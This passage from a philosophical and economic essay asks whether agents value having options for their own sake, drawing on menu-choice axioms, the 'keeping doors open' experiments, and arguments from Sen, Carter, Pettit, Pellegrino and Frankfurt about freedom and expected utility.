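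An agent that counts options fails the condition. It still wants the sunglasses on the stand when told that it will certainly rain, and no other news would change its mind. Menu choices can therefore separate the two motives if we can vary what the agent knows about the world. But the agent's uncertainty has to concern events that we can describe. A woman who doesn't know whether she'll feel like tea or coffee tomorrow may not connect her mood to any such event. She would then also want both drinks on the menu whatever we told her, even though she values the choice only as a means.

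### What the agent later picks

A more direct approach is to watch what happens after the agent has its menu. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine the agent's ranking of menus with a record of how often it picks each item. Write λ_A(p) for the probability that it picks p from menu A. Two axioms link the two kinds of data:

- If A ∪ {p} ≻ A, then λ_{A∪{p}}(p) > 0. An option that improves the menu must have some chance of being picked.
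- If the agent sometimes picks p when p joins A, and would still sometimes pick it after any small enough change to p or to the items on A, then A ∪ {p} ≻ A. An option the agent has a real use for must improve the menu.

The second axiom includes a condition about small changes to deal with ties. An agent might pick each of two identical cups of coffee half the time, yet it would be no worse off if one were removed. If one cup were slightly worse, the agent would never pick it.

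Under the first axiom, the agent values options only as a means. Ahn and Sarver prove that, given their other assumptions, the axiom is equivalent to a condition they call consequentialism, which applies the same-traces test to menus: if λ_A = λ_B, then A ~ B. That is, if the agent would pick the same things with the same probabilities from two menus, it must be indifferent between them.

When both axioms hold, a single set of tastes explains both stages, and the agent correctly predicts what it will want. How often it picks each option then reveals the probabilities of those tastes. Menu choices alone can't reveal them, because the formula for V(A) doesn't distinguish a state that matters because it is likely from one that matters because a great deal depends on it.

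When only the first axiom holds, the agent really has every taste it plans for, but it may also have tastes it did not foresee. When only the second holds, it may plan for tastes that never appear. Ahn and Sarver remark that this second pattern suggests a pure preference for freedom of choice, but leave its analysis to future work.

A customer who pays 20 cents extra to use a machine with both tea and coffee, and then always picks coffee, violates the first axiom, because adding tea improves her menu even though her probability of picking it is 0. She satisfies the second, because coffee is the only drink she has a use for and she values having it. She pays like someone who sometimes wants tea, but her choices show that she never does.

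The test can miss an agent that values options as an end but has no favorite. A customer who likes both drinks equally and tosses a coin picks tea half the time, just as someone with changing tastes might. We can tell them apart by making the tea slightly worse, for instance by serving one cup in a hundred empty. Someone who craves tea on half her visits will still pick it on those days, but the coin-tosser now has a reason to pick coffee every time. If the coin-tosser still pays to have the worse tea on offer, she breaks the first axiom.

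### The taste that hasn't appeared yet

A defender of the instrumental view can reply that the coffee drinker does sometimes want tea, but so rarely that she hasn't picked it yet. Her first axiom concerns probabilities, and no finite record can show that a probability is exactly zero. If she has a one percent chance of wanting tea on each visit, there is a 37 percent chance that she'll go a hundred visits without picking it.

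However, the longer the record, the more we have to assume for this reply to work. If she had at least a 1 percent chance of wanting tea on each visit, the probability of 300 visits in a row without tea would be less than 5 percent. So after such a run we can be fairly confident that her chance is below 1 percent. She pays 20 cents a visit to have tea available. For this to be worthwhile purely as a means, tea must be worth at least $20 more to her than coffee on the rare day that she wants it. That is hard to believe of a hot drink, though it is easy to believe that a fire exit is worth paying for even if nobody in the building has ever used it. Her record is therefore evidence of terminal value only to the extent that we can limit how much the unused option would be worth if she needed it.

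She may also be wrong about what she will want. Ahn and Sarver give the example of a diner who wants both salad and steak on the menu but always orders steak, perhaps because she wrongly expected to want salad sometimes. We can test this by showing the coffee drinker her own record and seeing whether she keeps paying. If she does, and agrees that she'll never want tea, error is an unlikely explanation.

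Even then, she might value something she does rather than the menu itself. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, an unpublished draft, models an agent that cares about the act of willingly giving up one thing for another, which can bring feelings such as guilt, pride or the joy of freedom. A customer of this kind pays to have tea available so that she can turn it down. Whether turning down tea counts as part of what happens depends on how finely we describe the trace.

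### Doors that shrink

In the best-known experiments on the subject, Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, gave players of a computer game three doors and a fixed number of clicks. Each click inside a room earned a random sum of money. Moving to another room used a click and earned nothing. In the basic game, all three doors stayed available for half the players. For the others, every click shrank the doors they weren't using by a fifteenth of their original width, and a door left alone for 15 clicks disappeared for good. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

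In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and every room paid 3 cents a click on average. The best plan was to enter one room and stay there. When the doors were permanent, players switched rooms 7.47 times on average, which cost them 8 percent of their possible earnings. When the doors could disappear, they switched 16.70 times on average and lost 14 percent.

These players didn't know that the rooms paid the same, so they may have kept doors open to learn more about them. In the second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks each, Shin and Ariely gave some players a practice round and told others that the three averages were equal. Both reduced switching somewhat, but neither significantly reduced the effect of the threat of losing doors. Players gave up on their first room after about 27 clicks when doors could vanish, compared with about 10 when doors were permanent.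 Shin and Ariely also counted how often players entered a room, clicked once and went straight back, which they call pecking and which takes two empty moves for a single sample. Players pecked more when doors could vanish, but only 0.36 times per game, against 0.07, so most of the extra switching was not of this obviously wasteful kind.

Curiosity is a less plausible explanation after the third experiment. All 86 players had 100 practice clicks before the 100 that counted, so they had plenty of time to explore. Some of them also paid 3 cents for each switch on top of the lost click. The threat still raised switching from 5.36 to 13.26 moves. The fee made only a marginal difference, but it may have been too small to be a strong test. Shin and Ariely say it doubled the cost of a switch, but their payoff table gives an average of 10 cents a click for this experiment, so the fee would have raised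 the cost by 30 percent.

### A door that can be brought back

None of these results shows why players wanted the doors open. Shin and Ariely designed their fourth experiment to separate a desire for flexibility from an aversion to loss. It had 91 players in five groups, and its rooms paid an average of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents a click. As before, one group played with permanent doors and another with vanishing doors. In the other three groups, players could bring back a vanished door at any time by clicking a box where it had been, for a fee of 0, 6 or 30 cents depending on the group.

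| Condition | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Permanent doors | 6.06 |
| Vanishing doors | 12.76 |
| Vanishing doors, free return | 10.38 |
| Vanishing doors, return for 6 cents | 13.00 |
| Vanishing doors, return for 30 cents | 12.12 |

The third row, where return is free, matters most. Clicking the box there has the same effect as clicking the door, so a player can do everything that a player with permanent doors can do, in the same number of clicks. Since the menus are the same too, an agent should play the two games alike whether it values options as a means or as an end. But the players switched significantly more often with free return than with permanent doors, and about as often as when a vanished door was gone forever. Shin and Ariely conclude that aversion to loss explains the behavior better than a desire for flexibility.

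A door vanishing from the screen is an event the player sees, and a utility function over traces can assign lower utility to traces that contain it. An aversion to seeing doors disappear is therefore not a modal value. Regret can work the same way, if a player dislikes the moment he realizes that his own neglect closed a door. So the experiment undermines the most natural reading of the first three, that players gave up money because they valued open doors.

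The experiment doesn't show that nobody values options for themselves. Each group had only about 18 people, so the groups with vanishing doors may have behaved differently even though no difference was found. Some players may not have trusted or fully understood the box. The game also measures only how much more people do when an option is under threat, so it could miss someone who valued having three permanent doors over one, since that person wouldn't need to click on anything to keep them.

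### Are the players making a mistake?

Two later studies repeat the basic finding and suggest that much of the switching is sensible exploration. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, had 63 students play slot machines in three imaginary casinos. According to rumor, one casino raised a machine's payoffs the longer a player stayed with it, one lowered them and one kept them level. In fact, staying with a machine had no effect on its payoffs in any casino.

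In the casino with level payoffs, students switched 5.5 times on average when rooms were permanent and 8.9 times when neglected rooms closed. The threat of closure had a much larger effect when students expected their current machine to run down. This makes sense if they wanted the other rooms as a means, because a player with a failing machine needs another one. An agent that valued open rooms only as an end would have no reason to respond to the expected decline. Students who expected steady or rising payoffs also learned to switch less, making between zero and two moves per 25 clicks by the second or third quarter of the game. In the last quarter, most of their clicks went to the better machines.

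However, the threat still had an effect in the casino that supposedly rewarded staying, where a spare room should have been least useful. Neth and colleagues regard keeping options open as an adaptation to environments where options often do run out. On this view, the remaining effect comes from people applying a usually helpful habit to a game where it doesn't help. The results alone would also be consistent with people placing a small terminal value on options in addition to their instrumental value.

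Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, used nine doors and 300 clicks. When every room gave 3 points on average, players with vanishing doors kept between four and six of them open to the end. When the rooms gave 1, 3 or 5 points, they kept between one and three. Although this drop seems to count against an agent that values every open door equally, keeping a door open also meant giving up more points in the second version. With equal rooms, a player can move to a threatened room and stay there, which uses one click and gives up 3 points. A player who has found a 5-point room has to leave it and come back, which uses two clicks and gives up 10 points. Someone who valued an open door at 6 points would therefore keep it open in the first version and let it close in the second.

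The players who faced equal rooms and vanishing doors still switched about four times in the final ten clicks, when an open door had almost no time left to be useful. Foresight can't explain this, but boredom might, because switching rooms gave players something to do and lost them only 3 points. The group was also small, with only eight of the experiment's 32 participants.

### Overpaying for flexibility

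Outside the door games, a more exact way to look for a terminal value is to calculate what an option is worth as a means and see whether people pay more. Gorji, Donkers and Dellaert (2024), in *A behavioral option value model of consumer product set choice*, do this for consumers who choose a set of products now and one product from the set later, as when someone picks a health insurer and only later a hospital. They split the worth of a set into the expected utility of committing to one product at once and the option value of choosing later, which they calculate in the same way as the value of waiting for the weather. Their model of actual behavior is

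worth of the set = value of committing now + γ × option value

A planner that values options only as a means gives option value a weight of γ = 1. The model also allows consumers to misjudge probabilities. In four experiments, Gorji and colleagues find that consumers give option value too much weight (γ > 1). They also cite Bown, Read and Summers (2003) as evidence that people will sacrifice expected utility to preserve flexibility.

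A consumer can have a high γ without valuing options as an end. The woman in the rainy town always takes the umbrella, so her option value is 0, and γ × 0 is 0 for any γ. A consumer with γ = 2 would pay double for useful flexibility and nothing for a useless option, whereas someone who valued the menu itself would pay for the sunglasses too. The estimate of γ could still partly reflect people who value the menu itself. If they pay a little extra for every longer menu, and longer menus usually have more option value, the extra payment may raise the estimate of γ in a model with no separate term for menu length.

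The simplest explanation is that people follow a rule of thumb that favors flexibility, because they find it hard to work out what they would choose in every possible future. Gorji and colleagues point out that complexity could equally have led consumers to neglect option value, so the direction of the error is informative. We would expect this error from planners whose models, like Anna's, usually leave out some hazards. Shin and Ariely note that even pigeons prefer flexibility, which suggests that the tendency doesn't depend on a considered view about the worth of freedom.

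### Testing for autonomy

These experiments all vary how many options people have or how long the options last. To test whether people value autonomy, an experiment has to keep the options the same and change only who chooses among them. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz studied this question in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014).

The same rival explanations arise here in new forms. A person who refuses to hand over a decision may be making an error by overrating her own judgment. She may be curious about how well she can do. Or she may expect to regret a bad result more if she let someone else bring it about. To rule out error, an experiment would have to ensure that she and the other person would pick the same item, and that she knew this. If she still paid to make the pick herself, the item she received couldn't explain the payment, though the act of picking might.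 That act occurs in one trace and not in the other, so even this result wouldn't show a modal value. Evidence of one would require her to pay for a power to overrule the other person that she was certain never to use.

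## What reasons are there to value options that will never be used?

Suppose a woman always drinks coffee but keeps paying to have tea available. Philosophers who write about freedom have offered several reasons for valuing an option like this. Many of the reasons concern events, such as an act of choosing or an insult, which a utility function over traces can reward or penalize. Others concern the menu itself, and only those would support a modal value.

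### Fasting and starving

The economist Amartya Sen holds that we should judge how well off people are partly by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and not only by what they actually do and are. One of his best-known examples compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both may be equally undernourished, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that fasting is a choice not to eat, and that an assessment of the two people should recognize this. *Entitlements and Capabilities* (2021) likewise argues that we can tell fasting from starving by looking at whether people are able to be nourished instead of whether they are nourished.

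The example shows that we can't judge how someone is doing just from what she has eaten. But a fuller account of what happens would already distinguish the two people, because one decides each morning to go without food and knows she can stop, while the other searches for food and is afraid. Crocker, in *Functioning and Capability*, notes that Sen counts choosing to eat as something a person does, distinct from eating, enjoying the food and digesting it. A utility function over traces can therefore give a high score to "chose not to eat" and a low one to "found nothing to eat."

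To apply the same-traces test, suppose two women keep the same religious fast in the same spirit, and each believes there is bread in her cupboard. One is mistaken, but she never opens the cupboard. If we record the bread only as an option, as we did with Anna's valley road, their traces are the same. Both women chose to go without food and neither is afraid, which removes most of the difference between fasting and starving. The only difference left is that one of them could have eaten. Sen thinks this matters too, and has described fasting as choosing not to eat when one could have eaten, which makes the option of eating part of the description of the act. He may be right, but the original example is weak evidence, because our reaction to it also reflects differences in fear and choice.

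Sen, in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives another, closer example. Natasha wants to go out this evening. In one version she goes by her own choice, and in the other the authorities order her to go. Sen says the order violates her freedom even though it forces her to do what she would have chosen anyway. He distinguishes the opportunity aspect of freedom, which concerns what a person can achieve, from the process aspect, which concerns how it comes about.

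The order is an event, so the two evenings are different traces. To remove it, suppose the authorities would have thrown Natasha out if she had decided to stay at home, but she leaves before they say anything and never learns of their plan. Nobody has insulted her or ordered her to leave. If her evening is still worse than one on which she was free to stay in, it's because she lacked an option she wouldn't have used.

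### How much freedom someone has

The philosopher Ian Carter has made the most detailed case for valuing freedom beyond its particular uses, chiefly in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). In an interview with Costella (*Grounding Equal Freedom*, 2021), he says he began by asking why people care how much freedom someone has, and not just whether she is free to do specific things. He concluded that the question makes sense only if freedom is valuable as such.

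Carter calls the value of being free to do a particular thing its specific value. The freedom to take the valley road has specific value for Anna because of what driving through the valley would do for her. Freedom has non-specific value if having more of it is good regardless of what it allows a person to do. Anna's freedom would have only specific value if the value of each particular road accounted for all of it, with nothing to add for the number or range of her roads.

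It's tempting to conclude that non-specific value must be terminal, because it doesn't depend on any particular option. But Carter allows it to take several forms, which we can apply to Anna's extra road:

| Form of non-specific value | Why an extra road is good for Anna |
|---|---|
| Instrumental | She can't foresee which roads she will need, so having more of them is likely to help |
| Constitutive | Having a range of roads is part of something good in itself, such as running her own life |
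| Intrinsic | Having more roads is good as an end |
| Unconditional | Having more roads is good as an end in all circumstances, whatever else is true |

"Intrinsic" here means valued as an end, not intrinsic in Moore's sense. No one needs to make the stronger claim that options are valuable unconditionally. A person can value open roads as an end and still think they have no value in a town where everyone is dying of plague.

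Money is a familiar example of the instrumental form. People want savings even with no purchase in mind, but savings would be useless to someone who was certain never to spend them or need them as security. Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, points out that this is the form Carter defends at length. The argument depends on ignorance, as in the umbrella example, so it gives Anna no reason to prefer her drive to Ben's if we stipulate that she would take the coast road whatever happened.

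The constitutive form is harder to classify, because we first need to know what the larger good, such as running one's own life, consists of. If running one's own life consists in reflecting and deciding, it takes place in the trace, and options matter only because they give a person something to decide about. If it also requires that the alternatives really are open, the modal fact that they are open is part of what has terminal value.

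### Making a difference by refusing

Thomas Hurka gives a reason to value options in themselves in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987). Someone who picks one of ten options is responsible for doing that one and for not doing the other nine. Someone who has only that one option does the same thing, but she isn't responsible for not doing the other nine, because she couldn't have done them. If it is good for people to shape the world through their choices, having ten options is better than having one, even when both people do the same thing.

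One reason to value an option that will never be used is that it lets the agent's refusal make a difference to what happens. This reason applies even when having the option changes nothing in the agent's thoughts or actions. Suppose that Anna and Ben each believe the valley road is open to them, but Ben is mistaken. Both decide against taking it after the same few seconds of thought. Anna isn't in the valley because she decided not to go, whereas Ben wouldn't have been there whatever he had decided.

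It is less clear that such a difference is worth much. Nobody wanted the drive through the valley that Anna prevented, and it would have harmed no one. A refusal seems more significant when the alternative is tempting or important, as when an official turns down a bribe. But we admire the official for the act of resisting temptation, and we would admire him just as much if the envelope he refused turned out to be empty.

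### Friends and masters

Philip Pettit argues in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) that several important goods depend on what would happen in circumstances that never arise. A friend, for example, must be disposed to help us even if helping became tiresome or more amusing company came along. An acquaintance who helps only because it is convenient could give us exactly the same help all our lives without being a friend.

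Pettit treats freedom in the same way. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes because the master never wishes to stop him. In the republican tradition that Pettit helped to revive, the slave is still unfree because he acts only with the master's permission. Freedom in this sense, called non-domination, requires that he be safe from interference even if the master's mood changed. List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, defend a similar view, which also requires the absence of constraints to be robust but does not build moral judgments into the definition of freedom.

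Pettit supports this with an argument adapted from Isaiah Berlin. Suppose that freedom required only that the door a person wants to go through be open. A prisoner could then free himself by learning to want to stay in his cell, which seems absurd. So Berlin concluded that the doors a person doesn't want to use must be open too. Pettit adds that a prisoner could also get the doors opened by flattering the guard, and that it is just as absurd to think he could free himself that way. He concludes that the doors must be open whatever the guard wants.

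The argument is strong as an account of what freedom is, but it doesn't establish that freedom is an end. Someone could accept every step and value freedom only because prisoners and slaves tend to have bad lives. To establish that freedom is an end, we need the same-traces test again, and a defender of utility over traces has two replies to Pettit's examples.

One reply is that the difference between having and lacking an unused option is a difference in what actually happens. A friend's loyalty is a state of mind he has now, and a citizen's protection consists of laws and courts that exist now. If the description of each state includes these things, the sequences of actual states differ. But the laws are valuable because they would stop someone from interfering, and we would value a different arrangement just as much if it gave the citizen the same protection. This reply therefore describes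 modal value, the value of what is possible or impossible, in different terms without removing it.

The other reply is that robustness is a kind of insurance, since masters die or lose their tempers, and friends who help only when it suits them are likely to let us down eventually. We can test this by comparing the strength of the concern with the size of the risk. If interference would lower utility by 1,000 units and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the expected loss is 0.001 units. A person might accept that risk from the weather without worrying and still object strongly to being someone's property at the same risk. Insurance explains only the 0.001, and part of the remaining objection may come from fear or from the humiliation of having to please the master, both of which occur in the trace. To exclude them, we can suppose that the slave believes his master freed him years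 ago. Many people would still think that he lacks something, and this seems to be a judgment about what the master could do to him.

Carter doubts that robustness identifies a distinct kind of freedom. In his interview with Costella, he asks whether a constraint must be significantly probable to count, or whether being possible is enough. If probability matters, the republican view amounts to the ordinary liberal concern with being prevented from acting. If possibility is enough, virtually everyone is completely unfree, because enough other people acting together could stop anyone from doing almost anything. He suspects that republicans avoid this choice only by changing the subject to a person's moral or legal standing.

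This is a serious problem for a definition of freedom, but less so for a terminal value, because an agent can care about some possibilities and not others. It might object to one person having the legal power to stop it, but not mind that a crowd of thousands could stop it if they all agreed. Its utility function would have to specify which possibilities matter, and standing may well be the right criterion. The agent would then value secure standing, which still concerns what others could do to it.

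### Does freedom only enable other goods?

Pellegrino accepts that unused options can matter but denies that freedom itself has value. He starts from an example that seems to favor Carter. Vasilij, in Moscow, and Rose, in New York, are devoted Communists in the 1970s. Neither feels coerced, and both are happy. Rose could have lived in many other ways, while Vasilij could only have been a Communist. If none of Rose's other options would have been any good to her, and we still think her life is better than his, the difference can't come from the value of those options, so it must come from her having more freedom.

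The example isn't quite a same-traces case, because Rose has chosen her party in a way that Vasilij has not, and she spends her free time campaigning for it. But Pellegrino thinks the argument goes wrong even if their days are identical, and he compares three other lives to show why. Ludwig is a great pianist whose family started him on the piano at five, and he never considered anything else. Franz is a slightly less gifted violinist who chose music for himself. Wolfgang drifts freely from one failed scheme to another and achieves nothing. According to Pellegrino, anyone who believes in the non-specific value of freedom must rank Wolfgang level with Franz and above Ludwig, which is absurd. He thinks Franz has the best life and Wolfgang the worst.

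That absurd ranking follows only if freedom is the sole value that counts, and Carter says that the specific and non-specific kinds both matter. Suppose that the three men's achievements are worth 10, 8 and 0. We can let freedom add 3 points to a life, or we can let it work as Pellegrino proposes, as a condition that allows achievements to have their full value. In the last column, an achievement counts for only half if the person wasn't free:

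| Life | Achievement | Free? | Freedom adds 3 | Unfreedom halves the achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franz | 8 | Yes | 11 | 8 |
| Ludwig | 10 | No | 10 | 5 |
| Wolfgang | 0 | Yes | 3 | 0 |

Both methods put Franz first and Wolfgang last, so the three lives can't decide between them.

Pellegrino has a better objection in what he calls the "liberal repugnant conclusion." If every option adds some value just by being an option, then a big enough menu of worthless options is better than a small menu with something good on it. This follows if each new option adds the same amount, but it need not follow if each adds less than the one before. If the first option adds 1, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2, so no number of worthless options can outweigh a good one worth 5.

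The two methods disagree about bad acts. If freedom adds value, a thief who could have been honest has at least one good thing that a coerced thief lacks. Pellegrino finds it more plausible that free wrongdoing is worse than coerced wrongdoing, and that freedom to choose among trivial options is pointless. His view seems right in both cases.

Pellegrino's view doesn't help someone who wants to score lives by their traces alone. If Rose's activism is worth more because she could have done something else, then the same activism gets different scores depending on what other options she had, even though freedom has no value apart from the activism. An agent that accepts this view would therefore still prefer Anna's drive to Ben's, as long as driving home by the coast is worth something. The agent then has a modal value, unless the act of choosing, which Franz performed and Ludwig didn't, enables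 the value.

### When more choice is worse

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin argues against the assumption that people should always want more options. Options take time and effort to compare, and they bring responsibility. Once a prenatal test for a disease is available, others may blame parents for not using it. An option can also expose its owner to pressure. A night clerk who can't open the safe is in less danger from robbers than one who can.

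These examples show that more choice is not always better overall, but choice may still have a terminal value that its drawbacks sometimes outweigh. The drawbacks all arise because the person who has the option, or someone else, knows about it, so they disappear in the same-traces test, where neither driver knows about the valley road.

Dworkin's more damaging suggestion is that we value being recognized as capable of making choices, rather than having choices, as an end in itself. This explains Natasha's objection to the order very well, because the authorities treated her like a child. It also explains why a man who never votes might resent losing the right to vote, yet feel nothing when his supermarket drops a brand of soap. Recognition and insult are things people do to each other, so a utility function over traces can include them.

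The suggestion works less well when the authorities keep their plan to themselves. Dworkin could say that they fail to recognize Natasha as someone who can decide for herself, and that this failure is an attitude they actually hold. But suppose they respect her judgment and have merely kept an old law that allows them to expel her. If she still has a complaint, it is about their power, not their attitude.

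### Which options count?

An agent that values its options as an end needs some way to tell how many it has, or how good a range they make. Counting the items on a menu fits badly with most of the reasons for wanting options. Garnett, in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, compares a fridge with fifty identical cans of Coke to one with five hundred. The second offers more choices, but hardly anyone would care. He also imagines a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but lets couples choose among many fonts for the license, which gives its citizens many marriage options but very little range.

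Carter measures freedom physically, by how much a person could change her surroundings. A second brand of washing powder adds little on this measure, because she could already wash her clothes with the first. Garnett replies with two wine lists, one with fifty different varieties and the other with fifty merlots. Drinking a chianti has much the same further physical effects as drinking a merlot, yet the first list offers a far more varied choice.

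Variety seems to be the better measure of opportunity, but it depends on how we group things. A poet and a baseball pitcher seem more different than a pitcher and a shortstop because of what we care about in a job. Someone who sorted jobs by their first letter would put the poet and the pitcher together. Robert Sugden concludes from such difficulties that no measure of opportunity, not even Carter's, which takes the perspective of physics, can be neutral between all the ways people might come to see the world. Garnett answers that our reasons for valuing opportunity tell us which perspective is relevant. He recommends a measure that combines the value of the particular options, their variety and their number. He gives number some weight because judgments of variety might be biased.

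Garnett considers a liberal state that has to compare the freedom of citizens who disagree about what is worthwhile. He gives five reasons for the state not to judge their options. The first three are that its judgments may be mistaken, that people need their beliefs challenged in order to know anything, and that society learns from experiments in living. These reasons are instrumental, and would lapse if nobody were ever going to use an option or learn from somebody who did. The fourth is autonomy, and the fifth is reciprocity, the idea that it's wrong to coerce people for reasons they can reasonably reject. Reciprocity gives the state a reason not to close Anna's valley road, but it doesn't obviously give Anna a reason to pay to keep it open.

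An individual agent has less need to be neutral, because it can measure variety by its own interests. But then much of the value it finds in a varied menu will be specific value, which depends on what it might want from those options. Any value it places on the number of options alone would remain even if it had no possible use for any of them, and the example of the Coke cans suggests that this value is close to zero.

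### An act of one's own without an alternative

Autonomy seems to require options, because a person who decides for herself needs something to choose between. Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, imagines a horse, Florence, whose ranger satisfies all her desires on a strict schedule. She is content, but she never chooses when to run, what to eat or which other horses to be with. Wilcox argues that Florence lacks something good in itself, the opportunity to determine the course of her own life. He adds that she never forms the more specific desires that a freer horse would have, such as wanting to swim in a particular lake.

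Florence's life differs from a freer horse's in what happens, since the freer horse makes decisions and Florence makes none. The example therefore supports valuing the activity of deciding, which doesn't require valuing what could have happened but didn't. Even deciding can be valued too highly, since a baby whose parents feed it well is doing well although it has chosen nothing. G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of people, on which a life is valuable only insofar as the person actively chooses most of it. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit 2001) sets out to answer that charge.

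Harry Frankfurt separated deciding from having an alternative in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). We can adapt his example to Anna's junction. Suppose a neuroscientist wants her to take the coast road and has secretly implanted a device in her brain that would make her decide on the coast if she were about to decide on the valley. She chooses the coast for her own reasons, so the device does nothing. She could not have decided otherwise, yet the decision seems as much her own as if the device had never existed. Frankfurt concluded that a person can be morally responsible for what she does even if she had no alternative.

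Critics reply that some alternative always remains. The device must respond to a sign, such as a flicker of activity in Anna's brain, so she could at least have produced that sign. Defenders such as John Martin Fischer answer that an involuntary flicker is too slight to make the decision hers. David Widerker and Robert Kane raise a further objection. If the sign doesn't settle what Anna will decide, the device may act too early or too late, and she could have decided otherwise. If it does, her decision was already fixed, and someone who thinks responsibility requires open alternatives won't agree that she is responsible. Philosophers still dispute whether any version of the example avoids both problems.

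We don't need to settle that dispute to assess the value of options. Even if Anna can still produce a flicker, no one would give anything up to keep that option. If her drive is no less her own act with the device in place, then whether an act is one's own depends on how the decision came about, and the trace includes that once states include her reasoning. So wanting to be the author of one's acts gives no reason to value an alternative one won't take.

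Anna still has a reason to object to the device, because the neuroscientist could overrule her and he decides which of her decisions will stand. Her position is like that of the slave with the kindly master. The slave may also be responsible for everything he does, yet he remains in his master's power. Frankfurt's example therefore does not refute Pettit's point, because a person can be responsible for an act without being independent of other people's power.

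### Options, ways back and independence

The case for valuing options as an end in themselves is weak, because most reasons for wanting variety depend on not knowing what one will want. Hurka's point about refusals is the best reason to value having more options when nothing is left to learn, but it gives little reason to value alternatives that are neither tempting nor important. Pellegrino's view adds some support, since it allows that a valuable activity can be worth more when the person had a real alternative. But one real alternative may be enough, so the view gives little reason to want many more.

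An unused way back is most clearly valuable as protection against mistakes. The terminal reading is more plausible when the way back is an exit from a relationship or a community. Some people think a marriage is worth more if either partner could leave, because each day together is then something they both choose. Others value a vow because it closes the exit. Both views can pass the same-traces test, since the partners may live identical days whether or not they could leave. But reversibility as such can't be the end in both cases, because on the first view it serves the partners' freedom to decide for themselves and on the second it is a drawback. Neither view gives Anna a reason to mind if the road behind her washes out when she will never turn round.

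The terminal reading is strongest for autonomy, specifically for independence from another's power. The experience of choosing and the authorship of one's acts are both in the trace, but the secret guard at Anna's junction changes neither. Many people would object to him even if they were certain he would never act, and would object much less to a fallen tree that removed the same option but gave nobody power over Anna. These people therefore value a fact about who could control whom, and having more options is no substitute for it. A guard ready to block one of Anna's ten roads would still have a power over her that nobody has over a driver with only one road.

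## Can an agent value options for themselves and still maximise expected utility?

A driver can mind the secret guard at the junction, even though he never acts, and still maximise expected utility. The sum of P(t) × U(t) leaves the guard out only because the traces do, and the theorems behind expected utility don't restrict what an outcome may include.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns an agent whose ranking of lotteries over a set of outcomes is complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that small changes in probability never make the ranking jump. The ranking must also satisfy independence, which means that if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, then for any third lottery Z it prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise at any other odds. When a ranking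 meets these conditions, we can give every outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The outcomes can be anything the agent can rank, such as a piece of fruit, a whole life, or a piece of fruit together with a list of what else was in the bowl.

### Writing the menu into the outcome

We can therefore split "apple" into "apple, chosen when a pear was available" and "apple, with nothing else available", and give the first a higher utility. Similarly, Anna can assign a utility of 10.8 to getting home by the coast if the valley road was open and 10 if it wasn't. If the bridge never floods, her drive is worth 10.8 and Ben's is worth 10, so she would give up as much as 0.8 units of utility for the open road while still maximising expected utility.

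She still values the open road terminally, because her utility function now includes it explicitly. To apply the same-traces test to her, we have to return to a description that omits the menu.

Amartya Sen calls an outcome that includes how it came about a comprehensive outcome. Fasting, which he describes as not eating when one could have eaten, is an example. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing, and that an agent with such preferences can still be a maximizer. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself. Suppose she always leaves the best chair for someone else. If there is an armchair, a sofa and a stool, she takes the sofa, but if the armchair is gone, she takes the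 stool. No fixed ranking of chairs produces both choices, but a ranking of comprehensive outcomes can, because "the sofa, leaving the armchair" and "the sofa, leaving only the stool" are different outcomes.

A choice that depends on the menu needn't reflect a terminal value, though. Sen also imagines someone invited to an acquaintance's home for tea. The guest might accept, but decline if the invitation were for tea or cocaine, because he would learn something about his host from the longer menu.

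### Combinations that cannot exist

Leonard Savage's version of the theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, but it requires the agent to rank every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. Suppose a shop may or may not have pears today. One assignment gives the agent "apple, chosen when a pear was available" in both states, but no act could have that outcome when the shop has no pears.

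The philosopher John Broome calls this requirement the rectangular field assumption. He noted that it conflicts with outcomes that mention what might have happened, as Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Desirability*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has a similar problem with outcomes that mention chances. "Won a prize that was certain all along" makes sense as an outcome, but the theorem requires the agent to rank a lottery that yields it half the time.

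Some choices that look possible also can't be offered, because offering them changes the options being compared. To find out whether an agent values having a pear available, we might offer it an apple from a bowl that also holds a pear or an apple from a bowl that doesn't. But the agent can reach the pear while it is choosing between the bowls, so whichever apple it takes, it could have had the pear instead. We can avoid this by asking the agent which of two other people is better off, as in the comparison between Anna and Ben.

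The problem matters more if preferences are only summaries of choices, as many economists hold, because a preference between things that nobody could ever choose then has no content. If preferences are judgments, an agent can make them about impossible cases too, though we may trust such judgments less. Either way, Anna doesn't need the theorem to act. She can write down 10.8 and 10, weight them by their probabilities and pick the best plan. She loses only one argument for choosing this way, that anyone with reasonable preferences must already be acting as if they did.

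### When any behavior counts as coherent

A more serious worry is that writing menus into outcomes lets us describe even erratic agents as maximizing utility. If an agent always makes the same choice from the same menu, we can give "x, picked from menu A" a utility of 1 if the agent picks x from A, and 0 if it doesn't. Every choice it makes then maximizes its utility, so we learn nothing about the agent by calling it coherent.

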